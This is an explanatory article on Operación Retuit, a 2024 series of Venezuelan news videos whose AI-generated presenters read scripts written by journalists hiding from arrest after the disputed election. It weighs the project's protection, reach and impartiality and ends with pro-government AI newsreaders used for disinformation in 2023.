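# Operación Retuit: AI news presenters and the protection of Venezuelan journalists after the 2024 election

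## Why did Venezuelan journalists stop showing their faces in August 2024?

Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet") was a series of short news videos about Venezuela that began on 13 August 2024, sixteen days after a disputed presidential election. Connectas, a Colombia-based platform for investigative journalism, coordinated it with an alliance of independent Venezuelan media. Its two hosts, La Chama and El Pana (slang for "the girl" and "the friend"), were AI presenters. AI presenters, or avatars, are computer-generated figures with synthetic faces and voices that read scripts. Human journalists reported the news and wrote the scripts, and the avatars appeared on screen in place of human presenters.

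Connectas's director, Carlos Eduardo Huertas, said in an interview for Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024) that journalists stopped showing their faces because colleagues still working inside the country faced much more risk than before. The added risk came from the 28 July election and the government's response to the protests that followed.

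### The vote and the missing tally sheets

Nicolás Maduro, president since 2013, was seeking another six-year term. His main opponent, Edmundo González Urrutia, became the opposition coalition's candidate only after the authorities kept its leader, María Corina Machado, and then her substitute off the ballot. In the early hours of 29 July, the National Electoral Council announced that Maduro had 51 per cent of the vote and González had 44, with 80 per cent of polling tables counted. It blamed the delay in releasing results on an attack against its data transmission system. Around midday it proclaimed Maduro the winner without finishing the count. The UN fact-finding mission's report, *Conclusiones detalladas de la misión internacional independiente de determinación de los hechos* (UN Human Rights Council, 2024), describes this sequence. A second bulletin, on 2 August, put Maduro at 51.95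 per cent and González at 43.18, according to *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), by the election observers of MOE.

The council never published the results machine by machine. Each of the country's 30,026 voting machines prints a tally sheet, or *acta*, with each candidate's total, and Venezuelan law entitles the parties' poll watchers to official copies, as the Carter Center's *Center Finds Democracy Thwarted in Venezuela* explains. Anyone with enough of the sheets can add them up to check the national result. Opposition poll watchers had set out to collect them, and on the evening of 29 July Machado announced that the coalition held copies of 73.2 per cent of the sheets. González's team put the scans on a public website. By 31 July the coalition had more than 81 per cent. The sheets collected by then showed 7,119,768 votes for González (67 per cent)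 and 3,225,819 for Maduro (30 per cent), according to Transparencia Electoral's *Preliminary Report Venezuela 28J 2024* (2024).

That is a gap of 3.9 million votes. At a similar turnout, the missing machines would have held roughly 2.5 million votes, so Maduro could have won all of them and still lost. The dispute is therefore about whether the sheets are genuine. CBS News reported that the government called them false, and on 22 August the Supreme Court upheld the official result. The Carter Center, a US organisation, had observed the election at the council's invitation. The head of its mission, Jennie Lincoln, told Chamorro, in *The Carter Center*, that her team had reviewed 24,533 sheets and agreed with the opposition's analysis. In its final report in February 2025, the centre validated the sheets and found González's victory irreversible, according to bne IntelliNews' *Carter Center's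 final report backs claims of opposition win*.

On 7 August, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the people behind the opposition's website for alleged forgery of public documents and other offences. The country's main news story was now based on documents that the state was treating as forgeries.

### Arrests and charges

Protests broke out on 29 July in at least 17 of the 23 states and in the capital. The UN mission counted 25 deaths in the first days, all but one from gunfire. It could not establish who had killed whom, but it concluded that security forces and pro-government civilians had used firearms in at least eight of the fatal incidents. By 3 September, Reuters was reporting at least 27 deaths.

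The government's arrest figures rose fast. The attorney general announced 749 detentions on 30 July, and Maduro spoke of more than 1,200 the next day and 2,000 on 2 August. Foro Penal, a Venezuelan organisation whose lawyers defend detainees free of charge, counted only the cases it had verified. Its total was 1,010 on 5 August, according to EFE's *Venezolanos detenidos en protestas tras comicios son acusados de terrorismo*, and 1,305 on 11 August, two days before the first video, according to Diario de Los Andes' *Protestas en Venezuela*. A week later it was 1,503, according to Primicias' *ONG de Venezuela eleva la cifra de detenidos a más de 1.500* (2024). *Reporte especial sobre la represión política en Venezuela 2024* (Romero and Himiob Santomé, 2025) gives Foro Penal's later totals as 2,014 by 30 September and 2,062 by the end of the year. Foro Penal's count took weeks to reach the 2,000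 Maduro had announced in early August, which suggests that slow verification accounts for much of the gap. The count also places nearly all the arrests before October, with the mass round-ups concentrated in the two weeks or so after the vote.

Foro Penal's vice-president told EFE that the "great majority" of the detainees were accused of terrorism. Many arrests were part of Operación Tun Tun ("Operation Knock Knock"), in which security forces went to the homes of people who had protested or criticised the government. The title Operación Retuit plays on that name.

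Counts of detained journalists vary with the dates covered and with who is considered a journalist. On 15 August, Caracas Chronicles' *Paúl León* (2024) reported that nine reporters and photographers had been detained since the election. A week later, the press workers' union, SNTP, knew of at least four facing terrorism charges, according to Latin America Reports' *Operation Retweet* (2024). At the start of September, Reuters cited Reporters Without Borders (RSF) as saying that the authorities had arrested at least ten journalists since mid-June and still held eight. Rueda (2024), in *Venezuelan journalists use AI to avoid government scrutiny*, reported that 11 media workers, including videographers, had been arrested over the previous month.

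These numbers were extraordinary for the press, though small beside 2,000. Pedro Vaca, the special rapporteur for freedom of expression at the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, told a mission of press freedom groups that he knew of no comparable wave during his time in office, except perhaps Cuba's in 2021. The mission, which included RSF and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), published its findings as CPJ's *Restricciones a la libertad de prensa y asfixia mediática* (2024). Five of the eight journalists then in prison faced charges under a 2017 law against hatred, which carries sentences of ten to twenty years. Venezuelan free-speech groups consider the law vague enough to cover almost any criticism.

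One of the eight was Paúl León, a 26-year-old journalism student. In March he had started filming for the online channel VPItv, replacing a colleague who had left the country. On 30 July he was filming a protest in the western city of Valera when more than ten police officers surrounded him. Two reporters got away. His girlfriend later said he had identified himself as a journalist, according to Diario de Los Andes' *Pasan a juicio a reportero Paúl León pese a ausencia de pruebas*.

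A week later, León faced accusations of terrorism and inciting hatred at an anti-terrorism court hearing held by video link. The authorities refused him a private lawyer, according to CPJ's *Paúl León*. On 25 August they moved him to Tocuyito prison, 433 kilometres away, without telling his family. His parents moved to be near him, and his mother or his girlfriend could see him for a few minutes every fifteen days, according to Diario de Los Andes' *Paúl León, del periodismo deportivo a pasar 147 días preso en Tocuyito*. On 22 October a judge ordered him to stand trial. He left prison on 24 December according to the union, or on 22 December according to RSF's *Five journalists freed in Venezuela months after election-related arrests*. The case stayed open, and León had to report regularly to a court and could not leave the country or speak publicly about the proceedings.

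The police detained León for what he was doing in the street, but reporters could also be identified from their published work. A journalist in Falcón state said security agents were following reporters' articles and social media posts and had filmed her at opposition rallies. Another fled to Colombia after an agent warned her that her name was on an arrest list. Both spoke anonymously for CPJ's *In post-election Venezuela, journalist jailings reach record high, media goes underground* (2024). Relatives were at risk too. After arresting the reporter Ana Carolina Guaita, agents offered to free her if her mother, who had worked on the opposition campaign, gave herself up. Her mother, who was in hiding, refused.

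### Other pressures on the news

The government cancelled the passports of at least 14 journalists without explanation, the director of the press institute IPYS told CPJ. One reporter told the press freedom mission that a colleague's passport was cancelled immediately after the colleague published a video of a protest where someone died.

The authorities also asked citizens to inform on one another. Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* describes how they used VenApp, a government-run messaging app, to gather the names and locations of opposition figures and of the poll watchers who had collected the tally sheets. By 19 August the app had disappeared from Google's and Apple's stores after many users reported it. But reporters' sources were already afraid, and a journalist in Zulia state told CPJ that trusted sources would no longer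 talk even with a promise of anonymity.

Traditional media offered little room for any of this. Conatel, the telecommunications regulator, has closed hundreds of radio stations over two decades and leaves many others without a valid licence. Vaca called this a kind of extortion, because a station can stay on the air but inspectors visit if it interviews the wrong person. After the election Conatel warned stations to "moderate their language", and for days they broadcast music, sport and entertainment. Businessmen friendly to the government have taken over many newspapers. More than 60 websites of news organisations and human rights groups were blocked, so readers in Venezuela generally needed a VPN, software that routes a connection through another country.

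That left social networks, where 42 per cent of Venezuelans got their news, according to a survey published in 2023. On 8 August Maduro ordered a ten-day block on X, formerly Twitter. *Censored Network*, by the monitoring group VE sin Filtro, reports that internet providers began cutting access within minutes and that Signal, an encrypted messaging app many journalists used, was blocked the same day. Measurements by OONI, a project that tracks internet censorship, found the block on at least 18 networks, although a few let users through until 16 August. The block continued after the ten days were up. Malay Mail's *Venezuelans regain access to social network X after year-long ban* (2026) reports that access returned, at first patchily, only on 13 January 2026, after US forces had captured Maduro. So when the first episode of Operación Retuit went out on X, most people in Venezuela needed a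 VPN to open the site, though the alliance also used Instagram.

### Unsigned work and joint publication

Newsrooms had begun to hide their staff before the avatars existed. Efecto Cocuyo and Caracas Chronicles, two independent sites, published articles without bylines. A veteran reporter in Carabobo state, who had spent years building a reputation for fairness, told CPJ that her editors now wanted her name off her stories to protect her. Other journalists covered their faces in live broadcasts or stayed off camera. Reporters went to marches posing as members of the crowd, without notebooks or press cards, and some had to check in with an editor every 20 minutes. Many left their phones at home or wiped them, since police could search a phone for contacts and footage.

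Outlets also published together. El Pitazo, Runrunes and Tal Cual had founded an investigative network, Alianza Rebelde Investiga, in 2016. Its coordinator, Ronna Rísquez, said in CJR's *For Venezuelan Journalists, It’s Like Maduro Never Left* (2026) that an authoritarian government finds it harder to attack many journalists than one. If a dozen sites carry the same unsigned story, the authorities have no obvious author to arrest, and blocking one site leaves the story up on the others.

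The alliance behind Operación Retuit followed that principle and combined two initiatives. Twelve outlets formed the first, Venezuela Vota ("Venezuela Votes"), before the election to share stories and spread the risk. Its first major project was a 36-hour election broadcast led by El Pitazo, with 50 independent journalists, 30 reporters around the country and more than 300 activists, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught*, an account by one of the participating outlets. The second, La Hora de Venezuela ("Venezuela's Hour"), was Connectas's project to bring Venezuelan reporting to a wider audience. Connectas is a regional newsroom based outside Venezuela, so it was well placed to coordinate the outlets, many of whose editors were already in exile.

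A written article loses little without a byline. Video is harder to make anonymous, because viewers expect to see someone, and people may recognise even an unseen narrator's voice. The Week's *How AI is offering journalists protection from persecution in Venezuela* quotes Huertas telling The Guardian that being on camera was "no longer so sensible".

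## How were the videos made, and what did the AI presenters say?

Huertas told Reuters that the alliance used artificial intelligence as the "face" of the information it published. Reporters gathered the news, their outlets checked it, and someone condensed it into a script a few minutes long for La Chama and El Pana to read.

The fullest record of those scripts is in Gustavo Bragança's undergraduate thesis at Brazil's Federal University of Pampa, *Uso de inteligência artificial na cobertura jornalística política em ambientes autoritários* (2025). Bragança, a journalism student, printed and analysed transcripts of 15 episodes. Their subjects include the arrests, conditions in prison, the block on X, a new law on NGOs, González's flight to Spain and a cabinet reshuffle.

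### From reporter to screen

Some scripts credit the outlet that reported the story, so it can be partly traced back to the original reporting. An episode on cancelled passports drew on interviews that Tal Cual and El Pitazo had done with human rights defenders. The script added a report from the NGO Laboratorio de Paz that officials had held some people for hours when they went to ask about their documents. An episode on discontent among government supporters drew on interviews that the site La Vida de Nos had done with Maduro's own polling witnesses. Two of them said they had received orders to discard records and erase evidence from election day. The presenters summarised the findings, so the reporters did not need to appear on camera.

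In most episodes the presenters told viewers that the content included "verified information from the media outlets" in the two initiatives, which suggests that the outlets did the checking. Neither Reuters nor Bragança describes a separate check of the finished script, and neither names the scriptwriters or the software. Hiding the writers' names is consistent with the project's purpose, but it is less clear why the software would be secret, if it was. Such tools generally turn text into synthetic speech and then animate a face so that the lips match. Without knowing which tool was used, it is hard to tell whether the two faces were invented or based on a real actor, as the stock figures of commercial avatar services often are.

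Reuters found that both presenters looked, sounded and moved realistically, and described El Pana sitting on a stool in a flannel shirt and chinos. Editors added recordings of real people, including Maduro and the mother of a detainee, who said the prison was feeding her daughter meat with worms in it. Bragança notes that the videos used the vertical format and quick editing typical of social media. Judging by the time codes in the thesis, most episodes ran two and a half to five minutes.

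Connectas shared the videos on its own social media accounts, according to Colombia One's *Venezuela’s Journalists Adopt AI Avatars to Avoid Censorship*. Nearly every transcript ends with a request to pass the video on "so the world knows what's happening in Venezuela", or words close to that. This also accounts for the plainer half of the title's pun, since to retweet something is to repost it to one's own followers. (A directory entry, IRCAI's *Operación Retuit*, describes the project as a tool that monitors social media for harassment of journalists. Nothing in the transcripts or the press coverage supports that, though the entry does also mention the AI hosts and the Instagram account where Connectas posted the episodes.)

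### Two Venezuelans who were not real

The names La Chama and El Pana were chosen deliberately. Bragança, drawing on Connectas's project page, writes that Venezuelans use *chama* and *pana* to express trust and closeness. The presenters also greeted their viewers as "chamos" or "panas". La Chama often asked El Pana a question, which he then answered.

The scripts used local expressions. When the Supreme Tribunal certified the election result, La Chama asked, "¿Qué arroz con mango es este?" (literally "what rice with mango is this?", or roughly "what is this mess?"). El Pana answered that Maduro, who had asked the court to check a result that he already accepted and that made him the winner, was like a batter who hits a home run and then asks the umpire whether the ball really cleared the fence.

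Colombia One reports that in the first video the presenters told viewers, "in case you haven't noticed", that they were not real. They said that artificial intelligence had generated them, but that the content was real, verified and produced by journalists. Global Voices gives the Spanish wording. Venezuelan viewers had some reason to want this clarified, because government-sponsored campaigns had used AI anchors to spread fake news about a year earlier, according to Caracas Chronicles.

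Later episodes shortened the statement to the catchphrase "even when we're not real, our content is". The phrase is clear in six of Bragança's 15 transcripts and garbled in a seventh, where La Chama seems to announce that the presenters *are* real. In the other eight, the presenters mention verified information but never say that they are artificial. The transcripts record only speech, so an on-screen caption may have disclosed this instead.

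### How many outlets and how many videos?

Reuters counted a dozen outlets, and Latin America Reports more than 12. Lejeune and Seymour, writing on a University of Oregon website, counted Connectas and 11 others. Bragança, citing Huertas, gives more than 20, and others have given figures of 14 and 15.

Much of the difference probably comes from the alliance's two overlapping parts. Venezuela Vota alone had 12 members, so a count of 12 may leave out members that belonged only to La Hora de Venezuela. Caracas Chronicles, which took part, put the combined total at "more than a dozen". The total also depends on what counts as an outlet. Global Voices lists ProBox as a partner alongside newsrooms such as Efecto Cocuyo and Runrunes, but ProBox tracks political activity on social media and does not run a news site. Colombia One adds that the project had brought in media from 13 countries, and a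 generous count could include some of those. None of these accounts lists every member, so the exact number remains uncertain.

Bragança's thesis, following Connectas's website, counts 15 episodes in August and September 2024 and calls them the first season. The debut of 13 August does not seem to be one of them, which would bring the total to at least 16. According to Caracas Chronicles, the debut included an item on a possible online summit between Maduro and the presidents of Mexico, Colombia and Brazil, and none of the 15 transcripts mentions one. The thesis's "episode 1" also dates the Supreme Tribunal's ruling to "last week", which places the episode at the end of August.

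The thesis's episode numbers also don't follow the order of events. Episode 7 reports that González left for Spain on 7 September, but in episode 14 he is still in hiding. Anyone using the thesis to trace how the series changed would have to date each episode from its contents.

### The episode on protest deaths

Episode 2 in the thesis covers the people killed in the protests after the vote. The government cited 25 deaths, while Monitor de Víctimas, a project in which journalists document violent deaths, had confirmed 23.

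El Pana and La Chama explained how the journalists had reached their figure. The journalists had visited morgues, talked to victims' relatives, and worked through local media and journalists they knew in cities where they had no staff. They found that all the victims had died from gunfire. Witnesses blamed police officers, soldiers or *colectivos*, the armed civilian groups that support the government. Most of the dead were under 30 and one was 15. They included barbers, security guards, street vendors and motorcycle-taxi drivers, and some had only been passing by. At least 15 children had lost a parent.

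The episode also gave the government's account. The attorney general, Tarek William Saab, blamed the opposition's *comanditos*, its local campaign groups, and said his office was investigating. In a clip that followed, the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, divided the deaths by circumstance but gave only percentages. The table shows these against both the announced total of 25 and a total of 21.

| Circumstance, according to Rodríguez | Share | Deaths if the total is 25 | Deaths if the total is 21 |
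|---|---|---|---|
| In violent protests | 76.2% | 19.05 | 16 |
| Near violent protests | 9.5% | 2.38 | 2 |
| Hate crimes | 9.5% | 2.38 | 2 |
| During looting | 4.8% | 1.20 | 1 |

La Chama objected that 9.5 per cent of 25 would be 2.3 deaths (2.375, to be exact), "which doesn't make sense", and that Rodríguez never gave whole numbers. She was right that the percentages could not have come from 25 deaths. They were almost certainly calculated from 21, the only total below 42 that gives all four percentages when rounded.

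Rodríguez does not state a total in the clip, so the reason for the gap is unclear. She may have been using an older count, or one that left four deaths unclassified. Either way, the percentages made sense for a different total from the one the government was announcing. A stronger script would have worked this out and asked what had happened to the other four people. The actual script left viewers with the impression that the official figures were nonsense.

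The episode's reporting has proved more accurate than its arithmetic. The UN mission's findings also pointed to gunfire in nearly every case, though the mission was more cautious than the video's witnesses about who had fired.

### Were the presenters impartial?

Bragança concludes that they were not, and he does not think they were trying to be. He used discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of a text creates meaning and takes a position. For each episode he noted the main subject, the sources cited, the message, any explicit judgements and whatever stood out because an AI presenter was saying it. He also noted the dominant news values, the qualities that lead journalists to treat an event as news.

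"Controversy" was a leading news value in 12 of the 15 episodes. The summary table counts nine episodes for "justice", six for "impact" and two for "dispute", but the tables for the individual episodes support only eight, five and one. Correcting these errors barely changes the ranking. The categories are also questionable, because Bragança set out to use a list of eight news values that includes neither "justice" nor "government", which he ranked second and third.

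The presenters' wording is stronger evidence. La Chama and El Pana gave opinions without attributing them to anyone. El Pana called the official results "clearly hard to believe", and La Chama described the arrest of a lawyer who had gone to help detainees as "a major absurdity". In the episode on X, La Chama said, without citing a source, that Maduro was probably angry with the platform's owner, Elon Musk, for mocking his intelligence.

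Bragança argues that the slang, the irony and the chat between the hosts served to make viewers trust the hosts. He calls this trust parasocial, meaning that it rests on the closeness people can feel towards a media figure who does not know them. He thinks it replaced trust in an institution. He also suggests that an avatar can voice a harsh judgement without exposing a human journalist to accusations of personal bias.

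This is a reasonable reading of what the scripts were meant to do, but it does not establish that viewers came to trust the presenters, because Bragança's thesis analyses transcripts and includes no audience survey. The thesis also does not compare the videos with articles or human-presented videos from the same outlets, so it is impossible to tell whether the avatars made the journalism more opinionated or whether the outlets already wrote that way.

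Some of his coding is also too broad. His list of explicit value judgements includes La Chama's objection about the 9.5 per cent, which is a claim about arithmetic, and the statement that some victims were protesting and others were passing by.

The thesis prints English transcripts, labelled as the original text, alongside Bragança's Portuguese translations, but the debut was in Spanish. The English contains mishearings, such as "descent" for "dissent" and "two" for "too", which suggests that he or a program transcribed an English-language soundtrack. If the 15 episodes were an English edition, that could also explain why the debut is missing. The Portuguese departs further, turning "silence descent" into the equivalent of "silence decadence" and "strong protests" into "violent protests". Conclusions about tone need some caution because the text is so far from the Spanish version.

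The main reply to the charge of partiality is that the presenters named their sources, such as Foro Penal and the Carter Center. They also gave official figures next to the competing ones. Six of the 15 episodes include a clip of Maduro, Rodríguez or Diosdado Cabello, a leading figure in the ruling party. The alliance may not have been able to get more than recorded speeches from the government, since officials were not answering Reuters' questions about the arrests either. The scripts also made at least one point awkward for the opposition. El Pana explained that the law did not require the electoral council to publish the tally sheets themselves, only to complete the count within 48 hours and release detailed results within 30 days.

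Bragança accepts much of this. He writes that the programme's credibility rested on the many sources it cited, not on the presenter. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that trust had become parasocial.

Naming sources lets viewers check a claim, but it does not make the selection of claims balanced. The videos usually quoted the government in order to rebut it, and did little to question the opposition in the same way. For example, the episode on the number of detainees gave Maduro's figure of 2,229, Foro Penal's 1,503 and the 1,100 of another NGO, Justicia, Encuentro y Perdón, and attributed each one. La Chama then asked why the government's number was higher and gave only the answer of human rights defenders, that it was a way to intimidate people. But Foro Penal was still verifying cases, and a later episode put its count at 1,834 by 16 September, so slow verification was probably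 part of the explanation, though the script never mentioned this.

One episode that cited its source also seems to contain an error. Using data from Alianza Rebelde Investiga, El Pana said that the authorities had arrested 17 journalists "in just one month", well above the counts in most reports from the time. Bragança's introduction, citing CNN, gives the same number for the whole period from March to August. If CNN's dates are right, the script attributed about six months of arrests to a single month. Like the arithmetic in the episode on deaths, this looks like a mistake made while condensing other people's reporting, which is the stage of the work we know least about.

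## Did the project protect journalists, and whom did it reach?

Huertas told Reuters that the project could get around the persecution because there would be no one to arrest. This was true of the on-screen presenters. La Chama is AI-generated, so the police could not find her at home, and nobody could recognise her voice from a phone call. But most of the work took place off screen, and the police could still arrest the people who did it.

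### What an AI presenter hides

A recording of a human presenter gives the authorities a face and a voice, and proves that the presenter took part, which is much harder to deny than having written an unsigned article. An AI presenter removes that evidence. It also allows the last stage of production to move abroad, because nobody in Venezuela has to appear on camera.

An avatar gives much less protection to a reporter in the street. The police arrested Paúl León while he was filming a protest, and somebody still has to film protests when La Chama reads the script. According to the transcripts Bragança collected, one episode reported that the authorities had sent a woman to prison for photographing them.

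The avatars did little to protect sources either. The polling witnesses who described orders to discard records ran the same risk whether a person or an avatar read their account, and the detainee's mother spoke in her own voice.

The outlets chose to stay exposed. Some scripts credited them, and Global Voices named several of the partners within a week of the launch. This helped viewers judge the reporting, but it also let the government identify which websites to block and which editors to pursue. Some of those in charge also spoke publicly. Huertas gave interviews, and Luz Mely Reyes, the director of Efecto Cocuyo, spoke on US radio about the danger of being identified, in a report carried by WUNC (2024). Some articles gave their writers cover by carrying the alliance's name as a byline, as Caracas Chronicles explained.

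Viewers who shared the videos, as the presenters asked, could also attract attention. From 30 July the Telegram channel CazaGuarimbas (roughly "protest hunter") published personal information about people who had demonstrated against Maduro. One of its administrators forwarded the first post to an official police channel within seconds, and the wider campaign lasted several weeks, according to an investigation in Diario de Los Andes. The campaign targeted protesters, not people who had shared the videos, but reposting an episode under one's own name was also a public act of dissent.

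### Did it keep anyone out of prison?

Neither Reuters nor Bragança reports that the authorities detained or threatened anyone over the videos, and neither does *Innovative Strategies to Fight Electoral Disinformation Campaigns*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's account of a talk Huertas gave in 2025. But none of them describes a case in which the avatars spared someone from arrest. The communications ministry did not respond when Reuters asked about the project, so it isn't clear whether officials ignored the series or had nobody to pursue.

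The project's anonymity makes its safety record hard to check. The names of its reporters and scriptwriters are not public, so nobody outside the alliance can compare them with the lists of detained journalists. A contributor could have gone to prison for other work without any public mention of the series.

Bragança nevertheless concludes that the avatars protected the journalists. He draws on the sociologist Manuel Castells, who argues that authoritarian governments depend on fear and on control of communication. Bragança thinks the alliance overcame that fear by separating the message from the journalist's vulnerable body. This explains how the avatars could have helped, but he relies on the transcripts, which can't show whether anyone was safer or felt less afraid.

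Arrests would probably have fallen even without the series, because it started just as the mass round-ups were ending.

Even a confirmed record of no arrests would be fairly weak evidence that the project protected journalists. Connectas's project page mentions 235 journalists, probably far more than worked on the videos. Suppose that, without protection, each had a 1 per cent risk of arrest over two months, independently of the others. The chance that none would be arrested is 0.99 to the power of 235, or about 9 per cent. If the risk was 0.5 per cent, the chance rises to about 31 per cent. These risks are invented for illustration, but they show how easily a small group could escape arrest by luck.

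A fair test of the avatars would compare reporters who used them with similar reporters who did not, covering similar stories in the same weeks. A comparison group would be hard to find because journalists elsewhere were also staying off camera and leaving their names off stories, as CPJ found. The alliance also took several precautions at once, so if its members were safer than other journalists, the reason could be joint publication rather than the avatars.

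Without the avatars, the alliance probably would not have put its reporters on camera, because they had already stopped showing their faces. It could have used captions, found a presenter in exile or made no videos, and reporters inside Venezuela would have stayed off screen in each case. The avatars therefore probably helped mainly by letting the alliance make videos with hosts without putting another person at risk, rather than by making its existing reporters safer.

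### What the reach figures measure

The best-known figures come from Connectas's project page, as quoted by Bragança. Connectas reports that 78 outlets in 18 countries published 528 pieces of journalism in the first two months. It also reports that 235 journalists from more than 31 Venezuelan cities multiplied the reach of their work, and that estimated reach grew from 6 million to 41 million users.

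The 528 pieces cannot all be different avatar videos, since there were only about 16 of those in August and September. The videos made up about 3 per cent of the total if Connectas counted each piece once, but their share could be larger if it counted every republication separately. The 235 journalists also seem to be the wider network, because a series of short videos would hardly need so many. Bragança applies the 41 million to Operación Retuit as a whole and does not say how much of it came from the videos.

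That figure is also larger than the number of Venezuelans in the world. Roughly 28 million people live in the country, and eight million have left, according to the press freedom mission's report for CPJ. Some of the audience was surely foreign, given the 18 countries, but a total this large is more likely to be an estimate of how many people could have seen the material. Such estimates often add up the followers or usual audiences of every outlet that carries a story, so someone who follows five of the outlets is counted five times, whether or not they watched anything.

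If Connectas used a method like this, reach could have grown sevenfold simply because more outlets joined. Bragança does not describe the method.

View counts would be a better measure of the audience, but neither Reuters nor Latin America Reports gives any. It would also help to know where the viewers were. Because X was blocked in Venezuela and some episodes were apparently in English, a video could be widely watched abroad but reach few of the people whose news the government was restricting. The available figures don't show whether this happened.

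### The archive of tally sheets

Connectas also lists a public archive of more than 25,000 tally sheets among the project's results. The sheets are on Google Pinpoint, a service that uses AI to help people search large document collections.

The archive almost certainly copies the opposition's collection, so it does not independently confirm who won. According to ALnavío, the opposition had digitised 25,073 tally sheets, or 83.5 per cent of the total, by 5 August.

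It is useful because it keeps the sheets available and makes them easier to search. With the people behind the opposition's website under investigation, a copy held elsewhere was a sensible precaution, though not the only one. Andrés Snitcofsky, Javier Smaldone and Niv Sardi had published a script for downloading the data, and the Colombian election observers of MOE (2024) used it to build a database of 21,952 sheets, organised down to the individual polling table. The avatars played no part in this, which is another reason to keep the wider project's results separate from theirs.

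### Press coverage and prizes

The series had only about 16 short videos but attracted a lot of foreign attention. Reuters, The Guardian, the BBC and CNN all covered it. GZERO Media's *Meet Venezuela’s new AI broadcasters* used the English title "Venezuela Retweets" and cited CNN's figure of 16 journalists detained since the election. CNN's report was still circulating in mid-November, and a summary in The Week (2024) described the avatars as a way to "shelter their real-life journalists". Much of the coverage relied on Huertas's explanation of the project, so repeated descriptions of the avatars as protective add little evidence that they protected journalists.

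ISPR's *Venezuelan journalists turn to AI avatars to combat Maduro's media crackdown* (2024) reports that ProBox, one of the partners, had already used an AI presenter called Boti to introduce a research report on disinformation. The group therefore had experience with synthetic presenters before the arrests gave it a new reason to use them.

In March 2025 Operación Retuit won a King of Spain International Journalism Prize for international cooperation and humanitarian action. The news agency EFE and Spain's development agency organise the prizes, which are worth 10,000 euros each. The jury chose that year's winners from 256 entries submitted from almost 20 countries. According to Casa Real, the Spanish royal household, the jury called the project "pure journalism" and "a cry for freedom in Venezuela", and praised the use of AI to "avoid repression" of journalists as original and innovative.

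The jury judged the journalism and the idea behind it, and cited no evidence about safety or audience in its published reasons. Three of the alliance's newsrooms, El Pitazo, Runrunes and Tal Cual, also contributed to another of that year's winners, a cross-border investigation into gold trafficking.

Later in 2025 Huertas presented the project at the Global Investigative Journalism Conference in Malaysia. La Chama and El Pana introduced themselves in a video, and one of them said their editors had created them to use the trust that the outlets were willing to place in two avatars. This reason had little to do with arrests. GIJN does not expand on it, but it makes sense for a joint programme because no single newsroom's star had to become the face of everyone's work. Huertas told GIJN that journalists who work together can "use the artificial intelligence to protect journalism".

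### After the first season

The series seems to have stopped after September 2024. Neither Casa Real nor GIJN mentions a second season. The presenters appear to have had no later role apart from the conference video, which may not have been new.

Journalists were still in danger when the AI presenters were retired. Many of the people detained after the election were still in prison when the prize was announced in March 2025, according to El Venezolano (2025). By early 2026, 23 journalists were in prison and 40 more faced prosecution, according to the Reuters Institute's *These are the exiled Venezuelan journalists joining forces*. The press freedom mission had found eight in prison in late 2024. The two counts may define a journalist differently, but the situation had clearly not improved.

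After Maduro's capture in January 2026, the opposition wanted to lead a transition and hold free elections by the end of the year, according to DW's *La oposición venezolana debate su futuro* (2026). But much of the old government stayed. Rísquez, of Alianza Rebelde Investiga, told the Reuters Institute that journalists inside the country still could not work openly, for fear of arrest and prosecution. CJR describes how exiled colleagues analysed and shared the news that reporters on the ground had gathered. This division of labour was much like that of Operación Retuit, with the exiles doing the avatars' job.

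Diosdado Cabello was still interior minister in July, when the press workers' union condemned his attacks on journalists and warned of growing risks for reporters after recent earthquakes, according to Confirmado's *El SNTP rechaza ataques de Diosdado Cabello* (2026). In August the government began talks with representatives of the National Assembly elected in 2015, which the opposition had controlled. Runrun.es' *SNTP* (2026) reported that the union wanted any agreement to guarantee freedom of expression. The union also complained that the talks had opened with restrictions on press coverage, according to Diario Primicia's *Sntp rechaza restricciones para cobertura de diálogo* (2026).

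Some of the imprisoned journalists have since been released, but not all are fully free. In June the Caracas branch of the national journalists' college demanded an end to court restrictions on six released journalists, according to La Verdad's *CNP exige libertad plena para 6 periodistas* (2026). In late September the union said five released journalists and media workers still had open cases, according to Confirmado's *SNTP denuncia que cinco periodistas excarcelados en Venezuela continúan con procesos judiciales* (2026). The law against hatred also remained in force that month, and La Verdad's *SNTP exige derogar la “Ley contra el odio* (2026) reported that the union demanded its immediate repeal.

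There has been some improvement in a few big cities, where the press institute IPYS found that press freedom had gained ground. Most of the country still has no local news, according to Caracas Chronicles' *What Remains of Venezuela’s Local Media?*

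## Is it right to use synthetic presenters to protect reporters?

Huertas defended the avatars in March 2025 at the International Symposium on Online Journalism (ISOJ), a conference in Texas. He had already told Rueda that the project was not "about being trendy". In the conference transcript, ISOJ's *Synthetic Media and Journalism* (2025), he argued that the danger to journalists was real. By his count, the authorities had detained 25 press workers since mid-2024, and 12 were still in prison. He also said that people did the reporting and that the avatars "do not pretend to be journalists". They play two young Venezuelans talking about work that professionals have done, and he noted that they told viewers at the outset that they were artificial.

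The evidence that reporters were in danger is strong, and the scripts drew on human reporting. The danger justifies hiding the reporters, but it isn't a reason to replace them with realistic human figures, since a caption or a cartoon character would hide them just as well. Most of the objections to Operación Retuit are about its use of realistic figures.

### The House of News videos

On launch day, Caracas Chronicles defended the project with the proverb "Lo que es bueno para el pavo, es bueno para la pava", the Spanish counterpart of "what's good for the goose is good for the gander". It reasoned that journalists could use AI newsreaders because such newsreaders had promoted the government's views the year before.

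The best-known example was House of News en Español, a channel that appeared on social media in February 2023. Its newsreaders spoke English, with Spanish subtitles. Two of them, Noah and Daren, came from a catalogue of 93 avatars offered by Synthesia, a London company, according to *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), an AFP report in The Star. One video claimed that a baseball competition had made a lot of money, although no official figures existed. The state channel VTV played the video, and one of its presenters claimed that people were discussing the numbers "in the United States and a large part of Latin America".

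The avatars made an unknown channel look like a foreign newsroom, so state television could present the channel's claims as news from abroad. Another pro-government video from the period alleged that the opposition's interim government was implicated in mismanaging $152 million. Its presenter, Emma, concluded that Venezuelans "do not actually feel there is any opposition to the government". The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) called the story fake and reported that YouTube had suspended five accounts, including House of News.

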